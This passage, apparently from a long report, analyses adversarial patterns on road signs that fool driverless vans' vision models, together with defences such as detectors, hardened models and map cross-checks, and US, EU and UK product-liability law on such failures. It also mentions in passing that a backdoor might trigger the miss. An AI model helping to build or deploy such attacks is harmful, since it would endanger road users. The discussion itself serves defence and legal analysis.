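Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and clean or check the picture before they trust the answer. Some programs blur or clean the picture to try to remove the attacker's change. Others, called detectors, try to recognise an attacked picture and raise an alarm. But attackers can learn to fool detectors too. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them, and that later work found detecting adversarial inputs to be as hard as classifying them correctly.

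A detector for adversarial inputs can still be useful if someone is available to respond to its alarms. NIST describes a commercial product that looks for fraudulent web pages and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, researchers found 100 adversarial inputs, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. An analyst can spend several minutes on a web page, but a vehicle must react within seconds. Most alarms will also be false if attacks are rare. If 1 sign in 10,000 is attacked, a detector that catches 90 percent of attacked signs but also flags 1 ordinary sign in 1,000 will raise about eleven false alarms for each real one.

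NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up, but says that all of them reduce accuracy and require more computing power. It considers building a model that both resists attack and stays accurate an open problem. In a presentation for the institute, Vassilev concluded that an organisation can't maximise both and must set its priorities according to what the product is for.

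### When hardening makes a vehicle less safe

An invented example shows how that choice might look for a vehicle. A standard model misses 1 ordinary sign in 10,000 and 90 percent of attacked signs. A hardened model misses 3 ordinary signs in 10,000 but only 40 percent of attacked ones. If p is the share of signs that someone has attacked, the hardened model misses fewer signs overall when

0.9p − 0.4p > (0.0003 − 0.0001) × (1 − p).

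The left side is how much hardening helps on attacked signs, and the right side is how much it hurts on ordinary ones. They are equal when p is about 0.0004, or 1 sign in 2,500.

| Attacked signs per million | Missed by the standard model | Missed by the hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 190 | 340 |
| 400 (1 in 2,500) | 460 | 460 |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 | 700 |

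If attacks occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the hardened model misses 150 more signs per million, and some of those misses could injure people no attacker had targeted, so a manager who declined to install it could be acting responsibly.

The calculation depends on p, the rate at which vehicles meet an attacked sign, and a manufacturer can do little more than guess it. One altered sign on a route that a delivery fleet drives 200 times a day counts 200 times. The rate can jump if somebody publishes a pattern that works on a popular vehicle. The calculation also treats every miss as equally harmful, but an attacker might choose a busy junction with a poor view. If a miss caused by an attack is twice as dangerous as an ordinary one, hardening becomes worthwhile at 1 sign in 5,000. Negligence law has its own cost-benefit test, but a company would need to have done a calculation like this before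 it could say that it had weighed the risk.

### Using the rest of the vehicle

The trade-off arises because a single model must handle both ordinary and attacked signs. A second source of information can reduce both kinds of miss. Suppose the vehicle in the example keeps the standard model and adds a map that shows 99 of every 100 stop signs. It stops if the model detects a sign or the map shows one, so it misses a sign only when both fail. If they fail independently, the miss rate for ordinary signs drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the miss rate for attacked signs drops from 90 percent to 0.9 percent. If 1 sign in 10,000 is attacked, the vehicle misses about 2 signs per million, compared with 190 for the standard model alone and 340 for the hardened one. It misses fewer signs than either model alone at every rate of attack, including zero.

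A vehicle that obeys whichever source reports a stop sign will make more needless stops. Its chance of missing a sign is the product of the sources' individual chances, but its false alarm rate is roughly the sum of theirs. If the map wrongly shows a stop sign at 1 junction in 500, a vehicle that crosses 100 junctions without signs each day will stop for no reason about once every five days, and the driver behind may not expect it. Someone also has to pay to keep the map up to date for as long as the vehicles are in service.

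The improvement also depends on the two sources failing for different reasons. If an attacker picks a junction missing from the map, or a temporary stop sign at roadworks, they have to fool only the camera, and their chance of success is again 90 percent. If the company builds its map from its own vehicles' camera footage, a pattern that stays up for weeks could even remove the sign from the map.

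Extra sensors may not make a product more robust. A second camera that feeds the same model will probably make the same mistake. Lidar could help identify a stop sign, which has a distinctive shape, but not tell a 35 mph limit sign from an 85 mph one. NIST finds the research on combining different kinds of data divided. Some papers report that models that combine them resist attacks better, while others report successful attacks on every kind of input at once.

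Sign memory is cheaper because it needs no new equipment, and most of the commercial cars in the road tests already had it. However, it also makes it easier to fool a car with a false sign.

When the sources disagree, a vehicle can slow down instead of ignoring the sign or stopping completely. At half the speed, it has twice as long to observe the sign, and its braking distance is about a quarter of what it was. Slowing down makes each false alarm less disruptive than a full stop would, though the lost time still matters to a delivery company, and slowing sharply on a fast road is dangerous. It also gives a prankster an easy way to hold up traffic by making the sources disagree.

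These measures are harder to compare than hardened models, because RobustBench ranks only models and a buyer can't look up the robust accuracy of a whole vehicle. A manufacturer has to test its own combination of camera, map and brakes, preferably with testers who try to defeat it.

In the stop sign case, nobody knows whether the postponed fix was a hardened model or a change to the vehicle. A hardened model might well have failed, since even the one in the example misses 40 percent of attacked signs. A map check would probably have saved the cyclist, whatever pattern the stranger used, if the map showed the stop sign at that junction. It required no new research and is a natural candidate for what US law calls a reasonable alternative design. A company that runs driverless deliveries presumably already had a map for planning routes, although that map may not have recorded stop signs.

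## When a known weakness counts as a product defect

A map check would probably have saved the cyclist, but that alone does not oblige anyone to pay her. Her lawyer would probably start with product liability, because it doesn't require her to prove that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the vehicle had a defect and that the defect injured her.

### Liability without fault

A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, however careful the maker was. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of proposals for the UK, gives the two usual reasons for this rule: manufacturers can spread a loss through insurance and prices, and injured people rarely have the evidence to show who made the mistake.

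*The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (2009) explains that liability depends only on whether the product is defective, not on whether the maker foresaw the danger. The engineer's report therefore matters less directly than it would in a negligence claim. But what people knew can still affect how much safety the public can expect and, in Europe, whether the maker has a defence.

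### The American tests

US product liability is mostly state law, which varies between states. Many courts borrow from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the design itself is less safe than it should be, and a warning defect if the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk.

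The delivery vehicle probably has no manufacturing defect, because every vehicle in the fleet carries the same model and the one that hit the cyclist worked as its makers had built it. If the model contained a backdoor, a claimant could argue that the product departs from its design, since the maker never intended the backdoor to be there. She would then not have to show that a better design existed, so her lawyer has a reason to find out whether the sticker triggered a backdoor.

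Under the older test, a product's design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary person expects a driverless van to stop at a stop sign, so the test looks easy for a plaintiff to meet, at least if people could still read the sign through the pattern. The company's best reply is *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court limited the test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The company would argue that nobody has an everyday expectation about how a neural network handles a printed pattern.

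Both descriptions of the accident are accurate, and the result may depend on which one the judge adopts. The cyclist's description seems more natural, since jurors know what vehicles should do at junctions. Her description would be weaker if the pattern could have fooled a human driver too, as Mobileye said of the tape on the speed limit sign. It doesn't matter that she bought nothing, because the same court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect the product.

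The other test weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. In the Restatement's version, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, practicable one that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In California, the claimant only has to prove that the design caused her injury. The maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

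The map check would be a better alternative than a hardened model, which might not have stopped this attack. In the earlier example with 1 sign in 10,000 attacked, the map check prevented about 188 misses per million signs, and 99 of those involved no attacker. Even if a jury thought attacks were too rare to worry about, more than half of the benefit would remain.

The jury would also have to consider the cost. Suppose the fleet passes 10 million stop signs a year and 1 miss in 1,000 injures somebody. The map prevents nearly two injuries a year, so if it costs $400,000 a year to maintain, each injury avoided costs about $213,000. A jury could easily find that reasonable for serious injuries. It might hesitate if the map also caused needless stops and other drivers rear-ended the vans.

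A claimant normally pays an expert to show that the alternative design would have worked. In the stop sign case, the company may have produced some of that evidence itself, because managers who postpone a fix to protect a launch date presumably think the fix is feasible. US federal courts do not let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove a defect, but that rule does not cover a proposal made before the accident. The company could still argue that the proposal was not a design, which would be fair if the engineer had written only that somebody should retrain the model.

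### Whether software is a product in the United States

A van, including its software, is clearly a product. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a Tesla with Autopilot defective in a case that involved no attacker. The car had driven through a junction in 2019 and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it.

If the supplier of the vision model delivered only a file or access over the internet, it can also argue that it sold a service or information rather than a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but extends the definition to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned faults in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

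Other courts have disagreed about whether similar software is a product. The same online gambling app was a product in one state but not in another, according to the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under a federal liability law, so claimants would not have to argue that they are.

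Duffourc also argues that AI products don't fit the usual tests for a defect, because they exhibit "behavior" while a traditional product has a static condition. But a vision model like the one in the stop sign case normally stays the same between updates and gives the same answer to the same picture, so an expert can test it much as they would test a brake. Her objection is stronger for products that keep learning while people use them.

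### The new European Directive

The European Union has replaced its 1985 law with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), an article from the legal publisher Legal 500. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so two identical vans that enter service a week apart could come under different laws.

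A directive sets out what the member states' laws must achieve, so the cyclist would sue under the law of her own country. The states have the same deadline of 9 December to pass those laws. If a state is late, she generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although her national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A lawyer would therefore need to check the national statute as well as the date. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* adds that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, which does not apply in Great Britain.

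The Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device, as a download or as a cloud service, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. American courts are divided on whether software is a product. Under the Directive, information and bare source code are not products. The supplier's vision model would be a product, and so would the company's vans, even if it never sold one, because a manufacturer includes a business that makes a product for its own use. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the company had built its van around such a model, it would be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the model would not.

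A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large, not the particular victim. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those the European Parliament and Council listed bear on the stop sign case.

| Circumstance | In the stop sign case |
|---|---|
| Design and technical features | Nothing else in the van made up for the missed sign. |
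| Reasonably foreseeable use | Vans on public roads regularly meet signs that people have defaced. |
| Ability to learn after launch | This matters only if the model goes on training in service. |
| When the product left the maker's control | The company still ran the fleet, so this had not happened. |
| Safety requirements, including cybersecurity | The result depends on the rules for this type of vehicle. |
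| Recalls and other safety measures | The managers had postponed the fix. |

The relevant use of the van was driving a delivery route, which is what the company built it for. The company might argue that the stranger's tampering with the road sign was not a foreseeable use, because the explanatory text limits such use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and tampering with a road sign is not lawful. But the stranger was not using the van. Whether his act reduces the company's liability is a separate question.

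Unlike the Restatement, the Directive does not require a claimant to produce an alternative design. She could still use the map check as evidence of what the public can expect, but neither a better product on the market nor a later update is enough by itself to make this one defective.

The European Parliament and Council also noted that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. Whether a printed pattern exploits such a vulnerability is less clear, since nobody breaks into anything. The EU's AI Act supports a claimant who argues that it does, because the Act lists adversarial inputs among the attacks that cybersecurity measures should address.

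### Proving it

The cyclist has never seen the model or the engineer's report. Under the Directive, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court may require the company to compile existing data and present it in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the van was defective.

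Courts also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The example given is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A van that drives through an altered stop sign also looks like an obvious malfunction to anyone watching, but the company would argue that an altered sign is not an ordinary circumstance.

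Another presumption helps a claimant when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. She need only show that whichever she finds hard to prove is likely. The legislators gave machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works to show that she faces this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and none of them applies merely because the weakness was known.

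Causation used to be a serious obstacle for claimants. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2020) examines how a Danish patient might recover damages after an attack on a surgical robot, and describes two cases that did not involve technology. In a 1939 case, cattle that had eaten a company's treacle died within a week, while the others survived. No vet could prove poisoning at the time, but the Danish Supreme Court accepted that nothing else explained the deaths. In 2003, the court rejected a similar argument from a grower whose roses had recovered after a change of peat.

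If other vans stopped correctly at the same sign after somebody removed the pattern, the cyclist's evidence would resemble the grower's. The van's own records would be much better evidence, because they could show what the camera recorded and how the model labeled it. If she proved a defect in how the van detects signs, a court applying the new rules would presume that the defect caused her injury, provided the injury was of a kind that the defect typically produces.

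### Updates and the maker's control

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The Directive keeps this defence except when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through a third party.

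A maker that can send an update can't avoid liability by saying that the danger arose after the sale. This rule matters for adversarial inputs because a model can become more dangerous without changing. For example, nobody may know how to fool a sign reader when it goes on sale, but two years later somebody may publish a pattern that anyone can print to fool it.

The European Parliament and Council stated that this does not create a duty to provide updates. A manufacturer may decline to issue one, but has to pay compensation if the product is then defective and injures someone. It is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install an update it supplied. A cyclist hit by a van whose owner had not installed such an update might therefore have no claim against the manufacturer on that ground, and would have to sue the owner for negligence.

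### What the Law Commission proposes for the UK

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods" and electricity, so it clearly applies to a van but may not apply to a model supplied only as a download. A product is defective under the Act if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. According to Legal 500's guide to the current law, courts judge that expectation as of the date of supply. They may use later information to decide whether the product met the standard, but not to raise the standard.

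The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has provisionally proposed changing much of this. Its proposals would count software and AI systems as products however they reach the user. Its consultation on the proposals, *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to act on them.

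Marks & Clerk list several principles that courts would use to identify a defect. One is whether the maker could reasonably have removed or materially reduced the risk at the time of supply, given the cost and feasibility, without compromising the product's benefits. This is close to the American idea of a reasonable alternative design, and it suits the map check well. Another is how the product compares with others then available that offered the same or greater benefits. If rival delivery vans already checked their cameras against a map, the cyclist could cite them as evidence.

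Courts would also consider how much control the maker kept over the product after supply and whether it used that control to deal with the risk. In the stop sign case, they would look at the months after the launch as well as the launch.

The least familiar proposal covers cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. As Mondaq describes it, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 percent, or contest it and disprove a presumption of defect. If a claim is worth £400,000 and nothing else is in dispute, accepting costs £200,000. Ignoring legal fees, contesting is cheaper only if the company thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) points out that the Directive has no equivalent. The proposal might not help this cyclist, because a claimant who has the engineer's report would struggle to show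 that the defect was exceptionally hard to prove.

These proposals concern individuals with injuries or damaged property. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government separately promised in its October budget to consult next year on liability for insecure technology in general. The promise was a single bullet point in a 166-page document and did not specify what kind of liability.

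### Can a danger be too well known to be a defect?

A company could cite the research literature to argue that everybody in the field knows classifiers can be fooled and nobody knows how to prevent it completely, so the weakness is just a property of the technology, as sharpness is of knives. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja discuss a version of this defence in Danish law, known as the test for "systemic damage". Applied to the van, the defence has three premises.

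1. The danger is known.
2. The danger is unavoidable.
3. A product is not defective because of a danger that is both known and unavoidable.

The main support for the third premise is a 2015 case in which a smoker with cancer sued a tobacco company. He lost because everyone knew that smoking was dangerous, and a smoker could not avoid the danger. This reasoning makes some sense for people who choose to use a product. The cyclist did not choose to use the product, and it is hard to see why other people's awareness of the danger should defeat her claim. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja add that judges may decline to apply the test even when the answer to both questions is yes.

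The first premise doesn't specify who has to know. Under the study's reading of the tobacco case, the danger must be known for the particular product, and a vague statement about all such products is not enough. A maker of surgical robots could not simply say that everyone has heard of hacking. Elsewhere the study refers to what the public at large knows. If the public has to know, the van company fails, because it would have to show that ordinary people knew its vans could miss a stop sign, and it kept the evidence in an internal report.

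The second premise confuses making a model immune to every adversarial input, which no known method can do, with preventing this accident. A map could have supplied the information that the camera missed. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja make a similar distinction for surgical robots. They think a manufacturer may be unable to stop an attacker from taking over the hospital's network, because the hospital runs it, but can build suitable defences against other attacks. Tobacco is a poor comparison because manufacturers have no equivalent safeguard to add to a cigarette.

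The defence therefore seems weak in the stop sign case, though the evidence is limited. The study interprets Danish law under the 1985 rules, concerns attacks on a robot's controls and signals rather than altered road signs, and describes no judgment about an adversarial attack. The reasoning behind the defence could also still apply in another form under the new Directive, because the public can't reasonably expect a product to be safer than anyone could make it. A company would have a better argument if its van had used every feasible check and a new kind of attack had still defeated them.

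Danish patients may not need to win this argument, because a public scheme compensates them if failed medical equipment most likely injured them, whatever caused the failure. They do not have to sue the manufacturer. Nothing in the study suggests that a cyclist hit by a van could use the scheme.

### Does publication defeat the development risk defence?

European law gives manufacturers a "development risk defence" if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. It may seem that any maker of a classifier lost this defence years ago.

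1. The defence fails if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made it possible to discover the defect.
2. Researchers had already published that models of this type are vulnerable to adversarial inputs.
3. It was therefore possible to discover the defect in this product.
4. The defence fails.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. A small firm therefore can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't read conference papers. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already held, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. An obscure or secret result may therefore not count, but the papers on stop signs were public and well known.

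The second premise is also true, but the third does not strictly follow from it. A manufacturer can know that some input fools every model of a type without knowing that a printable pattern will make this van drive through a junction. Most of the commercial cars Wang and colleagues tested resisted every attack the team tried, so a manufacturer could have read all the literature, tried the published attacks on its own product and found nothing wrong.

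The defence requires, however, that nobody could have discovered the defect, and a manufacturer can learn from published research where to look. Wang's team found the one weak stop sign function with a simple driving test, which the maker of that car could have run itself. Together, general knowledge and a practical test nearly close the gap between the second premise and the third.

An English case suggests that general knowledge of a risk may be enough for liability, even without a test to identify the defective items. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags. The High Court held that the development risks defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the fault in a particular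 bag. By the same reasoning, a maker who knows that some patterns fool models like its own can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which patterns.

The comparison is inexact because the blood services knew that some of their bags were infected, whereas a van maker might sincerely believe, after careful testing, that the vehicle as a whole could cope with a misled camera. The defence is most plausible for a new type of attack. Before anyone had published a way to confuse a pair of cameras with repeated stripes, a manufacturer might have had no reason to test for it. Even then, a maker that could still update the product when the research appeared would have to address the findings.

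A company might concede that it could have found the defect but argue that nobody knew how to fix it. That doesn't help with this defence, which concerns whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. The argument belongs to the earlier question of whether the product was defective at all. The judge in the blood case thought it irrelevant there too, because the public expected clean blood, but later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided the risk.

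The lack of a known fix for adversarial inputs matters more in the United States than in Europe. Under the Restatement, a claimant who can't identify a practicable safer design will usually lose a design claim. She could still win under the Directive if the public was entitled to expect a safer product, and the maker could not defend itself by arguing that no fix existed.

The rules will differ across Europe. The Directive allows member states to keep existing laws that deny the defence, or to remove it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies this. According to Legal 500, the Law Commission would keep the defence for the UK and make clear that courts should judge knowledge objectively.

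The company in the stop sign case could not realistically use the defence anywhere. Its own engineer found the weakness before the vans went into service, which shows it could be discovered. If the vans were defective because they lacked a second check, the company could have discovered that from its own design.

### Whether a warning helps the cyclist

Suppose the company had told its customers that certain patterns could make its vans miss a stop sign. Users who know about a danger can sometimes avoid it. A customer might have kept the vans away from difficult junctions, and the remote operator might have watched more closely. The warning would not have reached the cyclist, and even if it had, she could have done little except stay off the road.

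In the United States, a missing warning can itself be a defect, but the injured person would have to show that a warning would have prevented her injury. That depends on what the operator or customer would have done with it. If the operator had only two seconds to brake, a better manual would not have changed much. The company also can't substitute a warning for a better design. Under the Restatement's commentary, a maker should design a danger out when it reasonably can, because people miss or forget warnings.

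The European Parliament and Council took a similar position. A court has to consider the information supplied with a product as part of its presentation, but that information can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

Warnings have a larger role in the Law Commission's proposals. Several of the principles that Marks & Clerk list concern whether the maker gave people enough information to decide whether to accept a risk, or to avoid it. The firm wonders whether companies will respond with more disclaimers, and whether putting them in terms and conditions that people don't read will be enough. The principles about information work best for the person who buys or uses the product. The principle about risks that the maker could reasonably have reduced protects a bystander much better, since it doesn't depend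 on her being informed.

A public warning that describes the pattern in enough detail to help customers may also help an attacker. A manufacturer can instead tell fleet operators which junctions or settings to avoid while it prepares a fix, without describing the pattern.

### When the weakness emerges after sale

Many US states require a company to warn of a weakness it discovers only after selling its product. Under the Restatement, the seller must warn if a reasonable person in its position would. A reasonable person would do so when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it and can act on a warning, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A van maker can easily meet these conditions for the businesses that run its vans, but it can't identify every cyclist the vans might pass.

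The Restatement imposes no general duty to recall or repair a product after sale. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The original design may still have been defective, but the seller's later failure to improve it does not create a separate claim. The owner of the 2016 Tesla whose camera misread the taped sign might therefore have had a claim to a warning but not to a new camera.

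Under the Directive, a product that can receive updates remains within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer can be liable if the product lacks a necessary safety update. If the product can't receive updates and the manufacturer has no other control over it, a court judges its safety by what the public could expect when it went on sale. A manufacturer could in theory reduce its exposure to liability by selling vans that it can't update, but it would need a recall to fix anything, and a court might well decide that the public expects a driverless vehicle to receive updates.

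Claims under the Directive usually expire ten years after the individual product went on the market or into service, although a substantial modification, unlike an ordinary update, starts a new period. If a van injures someone after twelve years in service, its maker could therefore no longer be liable under these rules, even if it had known of the weakness throughout. The injured person might still have a claim under national negligence law.

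## Whether the attacker's act relieves the maker

Even if the cyclist proves that the van was defective, the company can respond that a stranger deliberately and illegally put the pattern on the stop sign. In the United States, it would argue that the stranger's act was a superseding cause, and if a court agreed, the company would owe her nothing. American judges have reached different results in comparable cases about poisoned medicine and stolen cars. The new European rules mostly exclude this argument.

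### Factual cause, foreseeability and superseding cause

An event is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The stranger's pattern passes this test, because the van would presumably have stopped at a clean sign. The lack of a map check also passes, if the map would have shown the sign. The cyclist's decision to go out that day passes too, so courts need a further test to decide which causes carry liability.

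In US law, a superseding cause is a later act by someone else that breaks the link between a maker's failing and the injury. Many later acts don't break that link. In most US states, whether an act does so depends heavily on whether it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the maker's position would have anticipated that kind of event. An attack can be foreseeable even if the maker could not have predicted the particular attacker, location or pattern. The more foreseeable the act, the less likely a court is to find that it broke the link.

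### The company's argument

The company could put its case like this:

1. A stranger deliberately and unlawfully altered the sign.
2. Without his pattern, the van would have stopped.
3. When a stranger's deliberate wrong makes a working product fail, that wrong is the only legal cause of the harm.
4. The stranger alone therefore caused the cyclist's injury.

The first two premises are probably true, but the second proves less than it seems to, because the van would also have stopped if the company had fitted a map check.

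The third premise is too broad as a statement of American law, though it has some moral force. People may generally assume that others will obey the law, and without some such rule a maker of kitchen knives might have to pay for stabbings. But under the American Law Institute's Restatement of 1965, a crime does not prevent the defendant from being liable if the likelihood of that crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving the lock broken careless.

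This reply works only if the company should have guarded against the attacker's wrong, and the cyclist can describe the missing safeguard in two ways. If she complains that the model was too easy to fool, she has to persuade the court that a van maker must protect the public from attackers. She can instead complain that the van relied on a camera alone, in which case the safeguard is meant to prevent missed signs in general, including signs hidden by mud or blown down by a storm. The company should then have reduced the danger of a van missing a sign and hitting somebody, and the attack is one of several ways that could happen. The second description is much better for her, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and pay less attention to how it came about.

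### The poisoned capsules

In February 1986 Diane Elsroth took two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules and died of cyanide poisoning. Someone had opened the package after it left the factory, poisoned some of the capsules and resealed everything so well that nobody noticed. The police never solved the murder. Her estate sued the manufacturer, McNeil, and the shop that sold the capsules.

In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), Goettel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed every claim without a trial. He did so even though a series of similar murders had shocked Chicago in 1982 and McNeil's own research had found that a skilled criminal could get past the seals without leaving a visible trace.

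He held that drug manufacturers have no duty to design their products to thwart criminal tampering, and that shops have no duty to prevent tampering that happens elsewhere. He did not base the decision on superseding cause as such. He reasoned that a rule requiring shops to keep behind the counter every product a criminal could poison would soon cover fruit and vegetables in open crates. He also held that the design was reasonable even if a duty existed. The package had three separate seals, the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that nobody could make packaging tamper-proof, and the estate's lawyers had offered no evidence of a better package. Warnings would not have helped, because there was no sign of tampering for a customer to see.

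A van company would rely on the first of these reasons, which seems to cover any criminal. But the poisoner altered the product, while the stranger in the stop sign case never touched the van. New York law often protects a manufacturer when somebody else modifies a safe product, for example by cutting away the safety gate on a machine. Goettel pointed out that a machine sold without a gate would raise an entirely different question, and the cyclist can argue that a van sold with no second check is like that machine.

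The estate had also tried a version of that argument, saying that McNeil should have stopped selling capsules because solid tablets are harder to poison. The judge replied that anyone skilled enough to reseal the package could have poisoned tablets too. A similar reply wouldn't work for the van company. It might say that the stranger would have put a bag over the sign if his pattern had failed, but the map check would have protected against the bag as well.

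The company's defense would be stronger if the cyclist complained only that it had not hardened its model. Hardening might not have stopped this attack, and the company could argue, as McNeil in effect did, that she was demanding perfect protection, which nobody could provide. But *Elsroth* is a single trial judge's reading of New York law, so courts elsewhere can decline to follow it.

### The cars without immobilisers

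The Kia and Hyundai litigation has gone better for the claimants so far. Between 2011 and 2022, the two companies sold millions of cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the key sends the right code. According to the cities that sued them, a thief needed less than ninety seconds to uncover the ignition with a screwdriver and start the engine with pliers or a USB cable. Teenagers in Milwaukee posted videos showing how. The cities wanted to recover what the wave of thefts and reckless driving had cost them.

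Kia and Hyundai argued in their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* (2023) that car thieves were "unforeseeable superseding causes". They called the videos an unprecedented campaign and pointed out that the cars had been on sale since 2011, while the trouble began only in 2020. They also said the cars complied with the federal anti-theft standard.

Judge James Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected these arguments in his *Order Regarding Motion to Dismiss* (2023). He wrote that theft is what anti-theft devices protect against. Under the law of all seven states involved, another person's act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. The companies cited cases in which owners who had left their keys in the car were not liable for what the thief did next. Selna thought a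 manufacturer selling millions of unprotected cars was in a very different position from one forgetful owner. Under the statute behind the federal standard, compliance does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

Later research casts doubt on the companies' point about the videos. The Los Angeles Times' *Kia, Hyundai face $1 billion in lawsuits over easy-to-steal cars* (2026) describes a study led by Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Car thefts in Los Angeles roughly doubled between the summers of 2019 and 2020, before the Milwaukee videos appeared, apparently because local thieves had found the weakness on their own. In Atlanta, thefts of these cars soared as soon as the story made national news in June 2022. A company that has never seen an attack on its vans therefore has little reason to feel safe, because attacks may start within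 weeks of a weakness becoming public, even after nine years without any. Selna did not accept that a long quiet period made the thefts unforeseeable.

His ruling was preliminary, so he assumed that the alleged facts were true and decided only whether they could support a claim. The claimants were also cities with policing bills, whereas an injured cyclist would have an ordinary personal-injury claim. In June 2025 a divided federal appeals court upheld the ruling under Ohio and Wisconsin law, according to the law firm Dechert. The appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the companies owed that state's cities a duty of care.

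The question of duty also decided *Elsroth*, and manufacturers have focused their resistance on it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America Inc* (2024) argues that foreseeability alone creates no duty to protect people from crime. The objection has some weight, since almost any product could foreseeably help a criminal. But Selna could also consider the complaint's allegations that the companies fitted immobilisers to every car they sold in Europe and Canada and that doing the same in the United States would have been a slight burden.

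Claimants have had mixed results in preliminary rulings. In March 2024 Selna dismissed Chicago's complaint but gave the city 20 days to amend it (Daily Journal, *Judge dismisses Chicago’s claim in auto anti-theft case*, 2024). *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports that he found several hundred insurers had sufficiently argued that the thefts were foreseeable. In September 2026 an appeals court let insurers pursue the Korean parent companies in California for more than $1 billion, but it ruled on where they can sue, not on fault. The manufacturers have separately settled with car buyers for $145 million and with state attorneys general for $9 million, but settlements set no precedent. No court has yet decided after a trial whether the thieves' acts relieve the makers of responsibility.

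The two sets of rulings differ largely because of whether a safeguard was available. Nobody showed the court a better medicine package, while Kia and Hyundai allegedly left out immobilisers, a standard device that they installed elsewhere. The map check is more like an immobiliser than a perfect seal, especially if the company already used such a check on some of its vehicles.

### Hackable cars and weapon scanners

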